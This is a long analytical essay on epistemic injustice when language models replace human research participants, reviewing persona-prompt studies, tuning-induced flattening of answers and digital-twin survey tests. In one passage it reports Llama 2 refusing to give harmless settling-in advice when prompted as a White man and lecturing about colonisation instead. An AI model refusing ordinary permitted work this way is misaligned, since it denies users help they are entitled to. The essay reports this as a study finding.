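Standpoint theorists have mostly explained why marginalised people get too little credibility, but Murray-Rust and colleagues ask why AI models get too much. They point to the habit of regarding machines as objective, the conversational form that makes output read like a person speaking, the social weight of the companies that sell models, and the "Whiteness" of the apparatus around the models. They also observe that a person who openly takes a position can be challenged and held to it, while a model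 faces no consequences for being wrong. Mollema adds that people find models reliable on common topics, such as the capital of France, and so often have no particular reason to doubt them on others.

These explanations are plausible, but they do not measure how much people over-trust simulated refugees. The most relevant evidence Murray-Rust and colleagues cite is that users rely more on a system when its interface makes it seem more confident, regardless of its accuracy.

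Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) say in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* that testimonial injustice by algorithm *requires* a credibility excess, with people believing the technology over the person it discredits. Hummel, who is sceptical of many such charges, accepts one case of this kind, that of NarxCare, software that American clinicians use to score a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. A study of one of its scores found that the patients it wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Clinicians in effect had to use the system, so its scores could override people who knew something relevant that it had missed.

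The patients could at least contradict the score, but when an agency replaces its respondents with a model, usually nobody is there to disagree. The model's excess credibility has its effect earlier, by convincing staff that they don't need to visit the camp. A researcher might also think the output is poor and use it because it costs almost nothing. She hasn't given the model too much credibility, so any complaint against her has to be about whom she failed to ask.

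### Two attempts at a system

Kay and colleagues divide the epistemic injustices of generative AI into four kinds, two testimonial and two hermeneutical. Mollema fits all four into a larger taxonomy and adds one of his own, "generative hermeneutical erasure".

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudice from its training text to a large audience | ChatGPT text claiming that families bereaved by the 2018 Parkland school shooting were hired actors |
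| Manipulative testimonial injustice | Someone deliberately uses a model to discredit a group | A guide on the forum 4chan to making white supremacist memes with Microsoft's image generator |
| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model lacks the cultural understanding to portray a group's experience | Midjourney pictures of Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors grinning like modern Americans in a group selfie |
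| Hermeneutical access injustice | People receive worse or different information because of who they are | GPT-3.5 giving a lower average death toll for an airstrike in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language |
| Generative hermeneutical erasure (Mollema) | Heavy use of AI gradually displaces a culture's own concepts | ChatGPT answers about what gives life to the body that leave out the Akan concept of *okra* |

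Some of these examples are weak evidence of injustice. The Parkland text comes from a January 2023 test in which the company NewsGuard asked ChatGPT for 100 false stories and got 80. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that this was a simulation of misinformation, not a real instance of epistemic injustice. OpenAI has also long since replaced the model tested.

Mollema's case for erasure rests partly on his own experiment. The Akan, a people of Ghana, explain human life partly through ideas such as *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he put four questions to ChatGPT, including "What drives a person?", and says that no answer will mention these ideas. He accepts that the model can define the words if asked, but he worries that people who rely on such systems every day will gradually stop thinking in Akan terms.

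The experiment is evidence about the model's default answers. But nothing in the questions suggested an Akan speaker, and the model might have produced the missing words if a persona prompt had described an Akan elder. The experiment also doesn't show that any Ghanaian has lost a concept. Erasure in Mollema's sense is a prediction about the effects of years of use. Another of his examples, the Chinese model DeepSeek's refusal to say who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is, looks more like censorship than like common ideas displacing a rare one.

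Of the five, hermeneutical ignorance is the most useful for AI stand-ins, because it describes a model that portrays people without understanding them. Amplified testimonial injustice also applies if a simulated refugee repeats what hostile newspapers write about refugees. But all five concern what a model produces or what information reaches its users, not a researcher who uses a model instead of asking anyone. Mollema's general tree covers this case under "participatory injustice", which means shutting someone out of a practice such as scientific inquiry, though none of the kinds he adds for AI belongs to that branch.

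*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, comes closer to the subject because it studies models that take the place of research participants. It distinguishes invalid science, in which a model's responses fail to capture what the researchers are studying, from epistemic injustice, in which models systematically misrepresent certain groups in their role as sources of knowledge. On this account too, the injustice lies in the model's errors.

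### Who is prejudiced?

A model has no ill feeling towards refugees, which is a good reason not to say that the model itself commits testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. Kay and colleagues invite confusion when they call generative AI an "unwitting perpetrator" of social biases. But people write the training text, select it and decide how to use the output, and any of them may be prejudiced. One way to check for prejudice among an agency's staff is to show them evidence that their simulated answers differ from what residents say. If they then change their method, they had made an honest mistake, but if they explain the evidence away, they begin to resemble Solomon, who went on believing that women could not reason even after studying beside able women.

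Fricker also allows that an institution can have a vice that its members lack in private life. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* describes police officers who hold no racist views at home but go along with racist jokes and stereotypes at work, because refusing would mean no longer being one of the team. A research company could develop a similar habit of treating some people as not worth travelling to see, although this would be a habit of cutting costs rather than of going along with a stereotype.

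A stronger objection is that a researcher who simulates everyone to save money doesn't seem to single out any group. Agnew and colleagues found that the reasons given in proposals for replacing participants were mostly speed, scale and cost.

In practice, she will often simulate only some people. Suppose her rule is to use a model whenever an interview would cost more than £50. Interpreters, travel and permits make refugees expensive to interview, so they are the people she ends up simulating, even though the rule doesn't mention them. Fricker mentions a similar case of what lawyers call indirect discrimination, in which a minimum height for a job excludes more people from some ethnic groups than from others, although no one intended it.

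If the researcher simulates everybody, bankers and landlords included, the objection largely succeeds, because she has not ranked anyone's word below anyone else's. Her results may still be less accurate for refugees than for bankers. That would be unfair in a different way, and experiments can check for it.

One could also accept that a model's portrait of a group is false but deny that the wrong is epistemic. AI researchers call the damage done by false or demeaning depictions of a group "representational harm". A film full of stereotypes does this kind of harm without stopping anyone from testifying. The Midjourney pictures seem to be another example. They misrepresent Native Americans, but the person who made them was not trying to find out what Native Americans think.

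A false portrait does become an epistemic matter if people use it to answer a question they would otherwise have asked the group, or if it makes them doubt members of the group who speak later. An AI stand-in meets the first condition by definition, so the objection is much stronger against some of Kay and colleagues' examples than against the charge that stand-ins wrong people as knowers.

### Injustice without a culprit

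Elizabeth Anderson offers a more general reply to the claim that nobody is prejudiced. In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012), she argues that justice is a virtue of the systems a society uses to gather and assess testimony, as well as of individual listeners. Fricker had already noted that power can work without anyone exercising it, as when members of a social group tend not to vote although nobody stops them.

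Christman lists three mechanisms in Anderson's account that can produce unjust results even when individuals behave innocently. One is unequal access to markers of credibility, signs such as schooling or standard grammar that people use to judge whether a speaker is reliable. The others are ethnocentrism, a preference for one's own group, and "shared reality bias", Anderson's term for the outlook shared by people who mix mostly with each other.

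All of them could affect the agency. A model's output is fluent, while a translated interview may be halting and hard to follow, so the simulated refugee has markers of credibility that the real one lacks. Staff may also find the output convincing because it sounds like their colleagues or matches what everyone in the office already thinks. If none of them has lived in a camp, no one is there to say that it sounds wrong. Fricker's original remedy was for listeners to correct their own prejudice. Anderson's is integration, bringing people from different backgrounds into the institutions that conduct inquiries, which for the agency would mean hiring or working with residents.

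Fricker concedes to Anderson that testimonial injustice can be structural when the speaker never gets to speak. An AI stand-in puts the people it replaces in that position, so the two philosophers' disagreement matters less here than in the case of a doctor who listens to a patient and then believes the computer instead.

But a structural account does not imply that every use of stand-ins is wrong. All research leaves most people out, so a critic has to show that researchers leave out certain groups more than others, and that this fits a wider pattern in whose views are heard. Hummel's demand for evidence applies here too, and meeting it would need a comparison of the groups that researchers simulate with the groups they still interview. A single study cannot provide that comparison, and a student with no budget who simulates forty refugees for a term paper adds very little to any pattern.

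Structural remedies also need people who believe in them. Christman argues that affirmative action in the United States has been less effective because many white Americans resented it and did not see its purpose. A funder that required interviews with residents could meet the same resistance. An agency might interview three people, file the transcripts, and still write its report from the simulation.

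### A wrong answer and a missing question

Some of these wrongs lie in the output. A model may misdescribe residents or lack the ideas they would use, and readers may believe the output anyway. Researchers can look for these faults by comparing it with what residents say, and developers may be able to reduce them.

Other wrongs come from not asking residents. They lose the chance to complain about the guard, to correct the question, or to work out together what is wrong with the water supply. A better model does not give them these chances, and could make such losses more common by giving agencies a better excuse not to visit. An agency can also commit either kind of wrong without the other. It could interview every household and then publish a crude simulated refugee on its website, or it could ask nobody and happen to get every percentage right.

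The police who ignored Duwayne Brooks did both kinds of damage, which makes the two easy to confuse. If a camera above the bus stop had recorded the whole attack and the police had arrested the gang within the hour, they would have lost no evidence by ignoring Brooks. But they would still have mistaken a terrified witness for a troublemaker because he was Black, and decided on that basis that he had nothing to tell them.

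## What do models say when told to speak as a member of a group?

Researchers can check whether a model misdescribes the people it stands in for by asking the model and those people the same questions. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) did this on a large scale in *Large language models cannot replace human participants*. The paper is the first version of their study of how models portray groups, which also recalled the history of blindfold research. It brought data to a largely philosophical debate.

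The study drew its 3,200 participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. It covered sixteen identities in the United States: three races (Black, White, Asian), three genders (women, men, non-binary people), four combinations of race and gender, three generations, and three groups defined by disability (ADD or ADHD, impaired vision, no disability). For each identity, 100 participants belonged to the group and 100 did not. Four language models each produced another 100 answers per identity, after a persona prompt told them to speak from that perspective, for example as a Black woman living in America.

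Two of the models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which researchers commonly used at the time. The others were small open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose makers had removed moralising replies from its training examples. The team ran all four in the summer of 2023. Developers have long since replaced them, so the counts provide little direct evidence about models now in use.

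### Four reasons to put an identity in a prompt

Wang and colleagues read fifteen papers on replacing human participants and sorted the possible reasons for wanting an identity in the answer into four.

| Reason | Why identity is in the prompt | A question from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Only someone with the identity can answer from experience | What is it like to be a woman in American society today? |
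| Relevant | Identity tends to influence the answer but does not settle it | What are your thoughts on immigration in America? |
| Subjective | The task is labelling or rewriting text, and people's judgements may differ by identity | Is this message toxic, and why? |
| Coverage | The user wants a wide range of ideas, whoever they come from | What would you comment on a friend's post about moving to a new planet? |

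The contingent question is the closest to lived experience, and any answer a member gives to it counts as valid. None of the fifteen papers had asked a model such a question. Wang and colleagues included it because they expected someone to ask one soon, now that companies had begun selling simulated participants.

For the relevant questions, they chose the political topics on which identity mattered most in a large 2022 election survey. For instance, the racial groups wrote about healthcare and criminal justice, and the disability groups wrote about immigration and climate change. Only the racial groups judged whether messages were toxic, and only the gender groups rewrote gloomy messages in positive terms, because the budget did not cover the other groups.

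### Comparing a model with insiders and outsiders

Members of a group (the in-group) answered as themselves, while non-members (the out-group) answered as they imagined a member would. For example, a sighted person might write what she thought a person with impaired vision would say about immigration. Wang and colleagues then tested which set of answers the model's output resembled more. They call it misportrayal when the output is closer to what outsiders say about a group than to what its members say about themselves.

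Resemblance between free-text answers is hard to measure, so they used six measures. Two of them compare words and pairs of words. The distance between two answers is one minus the fraction of their distinct words that appear in both. "Life is hard" and "life is good" share two of four distinct words, so they are 0.5 apart. One measure averages this distance over all pairs of model and human answers, and the other uses only the human answer nearest to each model answer. A second pair of measures does the same with numerical summaries of meaning, so "life is hard" can be close to "things are tough".

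The last two measures use a five-point scale. Participants scored their own answers, for example on how challenging the answer made life in the group sound, and GPT-3.5 scored the models' answers. One measure compares the full distributions of scores, and the other compares only their averages. Before comparing any text, the researchers tried to delete phrases such as "as a woman", because these would have made answers look alike for a trivial reason.

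For each identity, the contingent question gave 24 comparisons, from six measures on each of four models. The models' output was closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The pattern was similar but weaker for women and White men.

On the political questions, all four models again misportrayed people with impaired vision and non-binary people. The effect also appeared for women and Generation Z, but was much weaker for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wizard Vicuna compared immigrants who depend on other people to communicate with a blind person who depends on the spoken word. Both answers discuss immigration in terms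 of eyesight, although a blind voter might have views on wages, asylum law or a neighbour's visa.

The study found no misportrayal in the labelling tasks, because the models' answers hardly changed with the identity in the prompt. This is weak reassurance, because if Black and White readers judge a message differently, a model that labels it the same way for both personas has missed the reason for wanting several kinds of reader.

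All six measures use the same answers, so 23 out of 24 shows that the result for White people hardly depends on how resemblance is measured, but these are not 23 independent findings. Average distance also makes the model look less like whichever human group varies more. Suppose insiders' answers lie far to either side of the model's, while outsiders' answers cluster around it. The model will then be closer to the outsiders on average, even if both groups have the same midpoint. Comparing average scores avoids this problem, so it helps to have used several measures.

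Some participants may also have had a chatbot write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers for signs of this and suspected eight of the 100 people who wrote as women but were not, and none of the women. For non-binary people, the researcher suspected six outsiders and two members. Chatbot text would make the outsiders' answers look more like the models', and even six such answers could affect a measure based on the nearest answer. But for men and Millennials, the researcher suspected more members than outsiders, and none of the figures was high enough to explain the whole pattern.

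The category "impaired vision" raises a different doubt, because it included people who are colour-blind as well as people who are blind or have low vision. A colour-blind person can see a crowd at the border. The models apparently took the phrase to mean blindness or something close to it, so part of the gap may come from different readings of the phrase. Even so, GPT-4's answer would be odd coming from a blind person.

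### Why White people too?

Wang and colleagues connect misportrayal to a long history of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. Yet on the contingent question, the clearest case of misportrayal was of White people, the group with the least of that history. About half of the people who wrote as White people were Black, and more than a quarter were Asian. The models' portrayal of White Americans therefore resembled one imagined mostly by people of colour.

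One likely explanation is that White Americans seldom describe themselves as White. HispanicAd's *Most black adults say race is central to their identity* reports a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which about three-quarters of Black adults said their race was very or extremely important to how they thought of themselves, compared with only 15 per cent of White adults. A White man reviewing a lawnmower has no reason to mention his race, so the words "White person" turn up mainly in text about race, written either by other people or by White people who think about race unusually often. A model told to speak as a White person will draw on that text. This would also explain why the effect faded on political questions, which give the model a subject other than race.

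The study's test of names weakens this explanation. If the label "White" were the only problem, a typical White person's name should have produced more realistic answers, but it did not for White men or White women.

The scoring may also have contributed to the results. On the questions about race, outsiders made life in a group sound harder than its members did, and the models made it sound harder still. GPT-4 exaggerated more for White men and women than for Black men and women. A model whose answers get similar scores for every group will exaggerate most for the group that reports the fewest difficulties, even if it doesn't portray White people in any distinctive way. GPT-3.5 scored the models' answers while people scored their own, so some of the exaggeration may also come from the change of scorer.

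The result shows that the measurements cannot establish an injustice by themselves. They detect a difference between a model's output and what a group's members say, whatever the group's position in society. The claim that the error wrongs blind people more than White people also requires an account of what false portraits have done to each group.

*Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions designed to seem to belong to a particular race, draws on the psychologist Susan Fiske's argument that stereotypes help one group keep power over another by limiting what the stereotyped group can do. It also observes that even unflattering stereotypes of White people, such as the arrogant man or the vain woman, imply a superior position. An employer who believes that White men are arrogant may still hire one to run the company, but if she believes that blind people think only about blindness,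 she may not interview a blind applicant. In Fricker's terms, the prejudice against the applicant is systematic, since it can also affect how the applicant is treated in court and at the doctor's surgery.

This answer makes the harm depend heavily on history, which has consequences critics may not welcome. A count of misportrayals can't rank injustices, because a small error about refugees may do more damage than a large one about White people. The error about White people still matters in research, because a pollster who simulates White voters gets them wrong whether or not anyone has oppressed them. People also rarely have only one identity. Of the 100 participants with impaired vision, 78 were White, so a model could misdescribe the same person in two ways, only one of them connected to a history of exclusion.

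### Narrow groups and exaggerated differences

A model flattens a group when its answers vary less than those of the group's real members. Wang and colleagues measured variety by the share of unusual words in each answer, two measures of how far answers spread in meaning, and how many points of the five-point scale a set of 100 answers used. On the contingent, political and labelling questions, all four models varied less than people on every measure and for every group, except that Wizard Vicuna matched people at rewriting gloomy messages. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the scale's five points. Making word choice more random did not solve the problem, because the text became incoherent before its opinions became as varied as people's.

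The clearest example is pronouns. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models repeatedly described the difficulty of getting others to respect one's pronouns. Several non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts. One looked male, accepted any pronouns and said life was much the same as for other men, because people rarely knew they were non-binary unless told. Another was transmasculine and used both "he" and "they". An employer who read only the simulated answers might think a pronoun policy was enough.

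Models flattened White men too, so the argument that flattening does a special wrong to marginalised groups again depends on history. Wang and colleagues point to the long neglect of differences *within* these groups. Treating women as all alike made it hard to see that Black women face discrimination that White women don't. A model that describes all women the same way may hide that discrimination again.

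The same models that made each group too uniform also exaggerated the differences between groups. Their answers varied more from one identity to another than real people's answers did. A user who compares simulated groups could therefore conclude that members of each group agree with each other and have little in common with other groups.

Responses to the coverage questions also showed the related problem of essentialising. In one question, a friend announces on social media that she is moving to a new planet and asks how to settle in. Answering as a Black woman, GPT-4 opened with phrases such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", while as a White man it opened with "Hey buddy" or "Hey mate". Llama 2 began nearly every reply as a Black woman with "Oh, girl". When prompted to answer as a White man, it refused to give advice and warned about the harms of colonisation.

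Some Black women do greet their friends this way. The objection is that the question gave no reason for race to decide the greeting, and that using race didn't help a user who only wanted varied ideas, since personas based on hobbies or even star signs produced as much variety. However, these are selected examples. For the coverage questions, the study compared models' answers only with each other, so it did not measure how much the greetings differed from what Black women would have written.

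### Whose words are in the training text?

Wang and colleagues argue that models misportray groups because text rarely states its author's identity. When a text does name a group, its author may well be someone outside it.

Suppose a model's training text contains 100 passages naming blind people, and sighted authors wrote 70 of them, in medical articles, charity appeals and novels. A model that imitates those passages faithfully will mostly sound like an outsider. Learning the text more accurately would not help, because the imitation is already accurate.

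But a persona prompt usually asks for the first person. Suppose that blind authors wrote 25 of their 30 passages in the first person, while sighted authors wrote only 15 of their 70 that way, mostly in fiction. Blind authors would then have written 25 of the 40 first-person passages, or about 63 per cent. A model that uses this pattern well would sound more like an insider than the overall count suggests. How well a particular model does this has to be tested by comparing its answers with in-group answers.

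Another distortion would remain even if blind people had written all 100 passages. If a blind woman posts about immigration or football without mentioning that she is blind, a model can't connect her post with blind people. It learns about them from passages where blindness was relevant enough to mention. A persona prompt also mentions blindness, so the most natural continuation is one in which blindness matters. This explains the crowds at the border better than a shortage of blind authors does.

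Studies of training text support parts of the explanation. *AboutMe* (2024) used websites' "About" pages to learn who writes on the web, but left out race and gender because people state them less often there. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open collections of training text often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. Filters like the one applied to C4 can make this worse by removing what speakers of a dialect say and keeping what others say about them.

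Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four such filters and three systems that block a finished model's output. They tested them on web sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. Both kinds of system flagged sentences about transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. This is good evidence that text about these groups is removed. It is weaker evidence of misportrayal in the sense used here, because a filter that reacts to the word "transgender" will remove both a transgender woman's diary and a hostile article about her. The balance between insiders' and outsiders' writing changes only if the filter removes a larger share of one than of the other.

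The best evidence for the explanation in the study came from the test of names. Names typical of Black men and women often produced answers closer to the in-group's than the labels "Black man" and "Black woman" did. The explanation predicts this, because an author's name is one of the few signs of identity that text often carries. The failure with White names counts against the explanation, as does the lack of a strong effect for men, who are also often treated as the norm.

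### What the training objective rewards

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training models, doesn't reward a model for producing the most likely output or discourage a range of answers. Wang and colleagues claim that it does, and blame it for flattening.

Suppose the members of a group hold three views, in shares of 60, 25 and 15 per cent. During training, the model assigns a probability to each view and then meets one person's actual answer. Its cost is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. If *p* stands for the true shares and *q* for the model's probabilities, the average cost is

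−(*p*₁ ln *q*₁ + *p*₂ ln *q*₂ + *p*₃ ln *q*₃).

A model's average log loss is always lowest when it predicts the true split. For a split of 60/25/15, that minimum is 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A flattened model that predicts 90/7/3 has a slightly lower loss for each person with the majority view. But its loss for each person with the rarest view is 3.51 nats, compared with 1.90 for a model that predicts the true split, and its average loss is 1.25. If it gave the rarest view no probability, its average loss would be infinite.

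*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states that minimising cross-entropy means learning to match the distribution of the data. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, describe cross-entropy as a measure of coverage, since a model scores well only if it allows for as much of what people write as possible. When they measured models that had received only this kind of training, they found that the text became too varied as it grew longer, because early oddities led to further ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

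Wang and colleagues seem to confuse giving high probability to what people actually write with always producing whatever is most probable. A weather forecaster who says each day that there is a 60 per cent chance of rain may be exactly right, but one who turns that into "rain" every day will never predict a dry day. If cross-entropy isn't what flattens the output, something later must make the model favour the most probable answer.

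### Tuning a model into an assistant

That later step could be the tuning that turns a model into a polite assistant. Researchers test this by comparing a tuned model with its base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. The 2023 study could not make this comparison because all four of its models had been tuned. It included Wizard Vicuna to show that the problems occur without training in good behaviour, but that model had still been tuned to follow instructions.

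In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models tasks with a known right answer. They asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they told it to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it answered A in all 200 calls. But it described the 70/30 split correctly when asked to do so in a single reply.

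The failure matters to people who use silicon samples because they ask a model for one answer at a time and treat each answer as a different respondent. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o survey questions this way, repeating each combination of persona and question 50 times. In 57 per cent of cases, all 50 answers were identical. The study of sixteen identities needed 100 different women from a single label such as "Black woman", and a model cannot supply them if it keeps giving the same answer. The same consistency would not be a fault in a digital twin, since a real person might also repeat herself.

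Two experiments followed open models through successive stages of tuning: supervised tuning on sample answers, then tuning on people's or other models' preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Jang and colleagues measured how far the model's answers were from the mix they had asked for, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short profiles of World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries, describing traits such as age, faith and trust in others. Ziaei then divided the spread of the models' answers by the spread of the respondents' answers, so 1 means the two varied equally.

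| Stage | Distance from the requested mix (OLMo-2 models) | Spread compared with people's (Llama and Tulu models) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| After preference tuning | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.44 | 0.60 |

In Ziaei's experiment, supervised tuning halved the spread, while the share of people whose answers the model predicted correctly rose by less than one percentage point. The base model had a slightly different prompt format, which may account for some of the drop in spread. To check the cause another way, Jang and colleagues applied a quarter of the change that tuning makes to a model's internal numbers, then half, and so on. The error grew as they applied more of the change, even beyond the full amount. Training a different model on trillions more words of ordinary text and code had no such effect.

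Supervised tuning also uses cross-entropy, but it trains the model to match a new and much narrower set of texts, the sample answers of a helpful assistant. The result depends on those answers rather than on the formula, so it doesn't support the original explanation. If the answers are all measured and courteous, a model that matches them perfectly will be too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised tuning can move a model towards the right amount of variety whether it starts with too little or too much, depending on the model and the data.

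Preference tuning trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that this greatly overrepresents the majority's preference. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often before tuning, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the odds for the first answer become (0.6/0.4) raised to the tenth power, about 58 to 1. The tuned model will give the first answer 98 per cent of the time and the second, which 40 per cent of raters prefer, only 2 per cent of the time. Raters also tend to favour conventional wording, even when the answers are equally correct.

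The measurements only partly agree with this theory. Preference tuning made the problem worse in the OLMo-2 models but slightly widened the spread in Ziaei's experiment, where most of the loss had happened before that stage. The two experiments measure different things, and real tuning rarely reaches the mathematical optimum. Supervised tuning is the better-supported cause, since Jang and colleagues also found the loss in a model whose developers describe no preference-tuning stage.

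Tuning may also explain why simulated groups differ too much. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 questions about economics from an American survey. The tuned models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording. The tuned models also roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank those differences to about 70 per cent of their real size. One explanation the researchers offer is that a tuned model plays an assistant who is playing a Republican, so the same character plays every simulated person. They did not test this against the simpler possibility that tuning just makes output less random. Their groups were mostly political and did not include disabled people or racial groups, for whom the exaggeration could be larger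 or smaller.

### Missing subgroups

A model might also make a group seem more uniform than it is because it lacks information about the smaller groups within it. The label "non-binary person" doesn't show whether someone passes as a man or argues with strangers about pronouns every week. A model given only that label has no basis for choosing the answer that fits a particular person.

A model can still reproduce a group's mix of answers when the prompt lacks detail. If half the group would give one answer and half another, a model that gives each answer half the time matches that variety, even without information about subgroups. Missing detail leads to flattening only if the model, or the person using it, always picks the single most likely answer.

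Underrepresentation in the training text is a more serious problem. Suppose people who pass unnoticed make up half of the group but write only a tenth of the passages about being non-binary, because they have less to complain about. A model that matches the text exactly will then give their answer 10 per cent of the time. If the two answers count as 0 and 1, the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The model flattens the group even without tuning, and even though training with cross-entropy has worked as intended.

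Ziaei's experiment helps to separate these causes. Every version of the model received the same details about each respondent, and the tuned versions were all built from the same base model, so they shared its original training text. Gaps in the profiles or in that text therefore cannot explain why the spread of answers halved after supervised tuning. Those gaps may well explain why the base model predicted individuals poorly. Its answers varied more than people's, but it was right only 50.3 per cent of the time, while guessing the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 per cent.

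Wang and colleagues argued that newer models would probably keep both faults as long as developers trained them in the same way. For flattening, this now looks too pessimistic, since the loss of variety depends largely on how developers tune a model, which they can change without collecting the training text again. Misportrayal is harder to remove, because a model could reproduce the full variety of those 100 passages about blind people and still draw mostly on sighted authors, who wrote 70 of them.

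## Have newer models and richer profiles closed the gap?

Newer models and richer profiles have made AI stand-ins better at some tasks, such as predicting how a well-documented person will answer another survey question, but they have not made simulated groups reliable. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 can look contradictory, partly because researchers use different measures, and a stand-in can do well on one and badly on another.

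### Twins of a survey panel

In 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built digital twins of people on its survey panel. Pew gave a language model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, and asked the model to complete new questionnaires as that person (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

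Pew is not neutral, because it believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public, but it could check its twins against real polls. Large errors affected Republicans, as they did White participants in the 2023 study of sixteen identities, so such errors are not limited to groups with a long history of exclusion.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, also tested twins in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, but it missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Its overall error was 6.6 points, but its error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The overall error can be smaller than the group errors because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If a system puts Democrats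 14 points too low and Republicans 12 points too high, the national figure may look nearly right.

Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces chance variation, but it can't correct a mistake that every twin shares. Newer models and live news didn't help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes a similar pattern in the company's first test. Simulated answers were off by only about 4 points on Trump's approval rating, a much-polled and polarising subject, but they generally matched reality poorly. The company has a commercial reason to publish such results, but Pew also found that twins represent groups badly. The errors went in opposite directions, with THESEUS pulling every party towards an even split and Pew's twins exaggerating the differences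 between groups.

### Less accurate than the survey average

A persona prompt is useful only if researchers can learn more about a group from it than from the survey's overall result. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested this with three leading models and questions from ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada. The questions covered seven topics, including health, crime and employment, and the prompts described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group.

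Accuracy was worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, the models erased differences between groups in access to services and other parts of lived experience, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. Erasing differences bears most directly on the charge of epistemic injustice. If poor patients wait longer for a doctor but a model describes the same wait for rich and poor, a health planner who relies on it won't see the disparity.

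A model can be less accurate than the survey average and still contain information about how groups differ. Suppose 30 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of an equally large group support a policy. The average, 40 per cent, is off by 10 points for each group. A model that predicts 15 and 65 per cent is off by 15 points for each, but it correctly predicts which group is more supportive. A researcher also has to run the survey to learn its average, so the average can't replace a model on a question nobody has asked. But people use persona prompts to learn about particular groups, and in Ratto's tests the prompts added more error than accurate information.

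da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, looked more closely at this kind of failure. Ratto belongs to the same team, so the two results are not fully independent. The team divided World Values Survey respondents from five countries into as many as 687 narrow groups, by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They then compared real and simulated answers about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. The survey average matched or beat the model in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and way of taking the answer. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

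The team scored three features of the output separately. Accuracy measures how close the model's answers are to each group's, and adaptability measures whether the groups differ from each other by the right amount. Structure measures whether groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the simulation. Median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but median structure was 0.06. A model that gives answers near the middle can come fairly close to every group and still fail almost entirely to reproduce which groups resemble each other.

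Some of the poor structure may come from the survey. Groups this narrow contain few real people, so some differences between them are due to chance in who answered, and no model could predict those. This would not explain why the average did better than the models, since chance differences hurt both. The structure score also compares only the distances between groups and ignores their direction. A model that swapped the most and least religious groups could therefore still score well, but even so, the models scored near zero.

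### How fifty groups look from outside

Two sets of answers can have the same average and still differ greatly. Suppose half of the people in a survey answer 2 on a five-point scale and half answer 4, while a model always answers 3. Both averages are 3, but nobody gave the model's answer. The Wasserstein distance captures this difference by measuring the smallest average distance the answers in one set would have to move to match the other. Here, each of the model's answers has to move one point, half of them down and half up, so the distance is 1. To score accuracy, *Population Fidelity* divides this distance by the longest possible move, which is four points on a five-point scale, and subtracts the result from 1. The model's error would be 0.25 and its accuracy 0.75.

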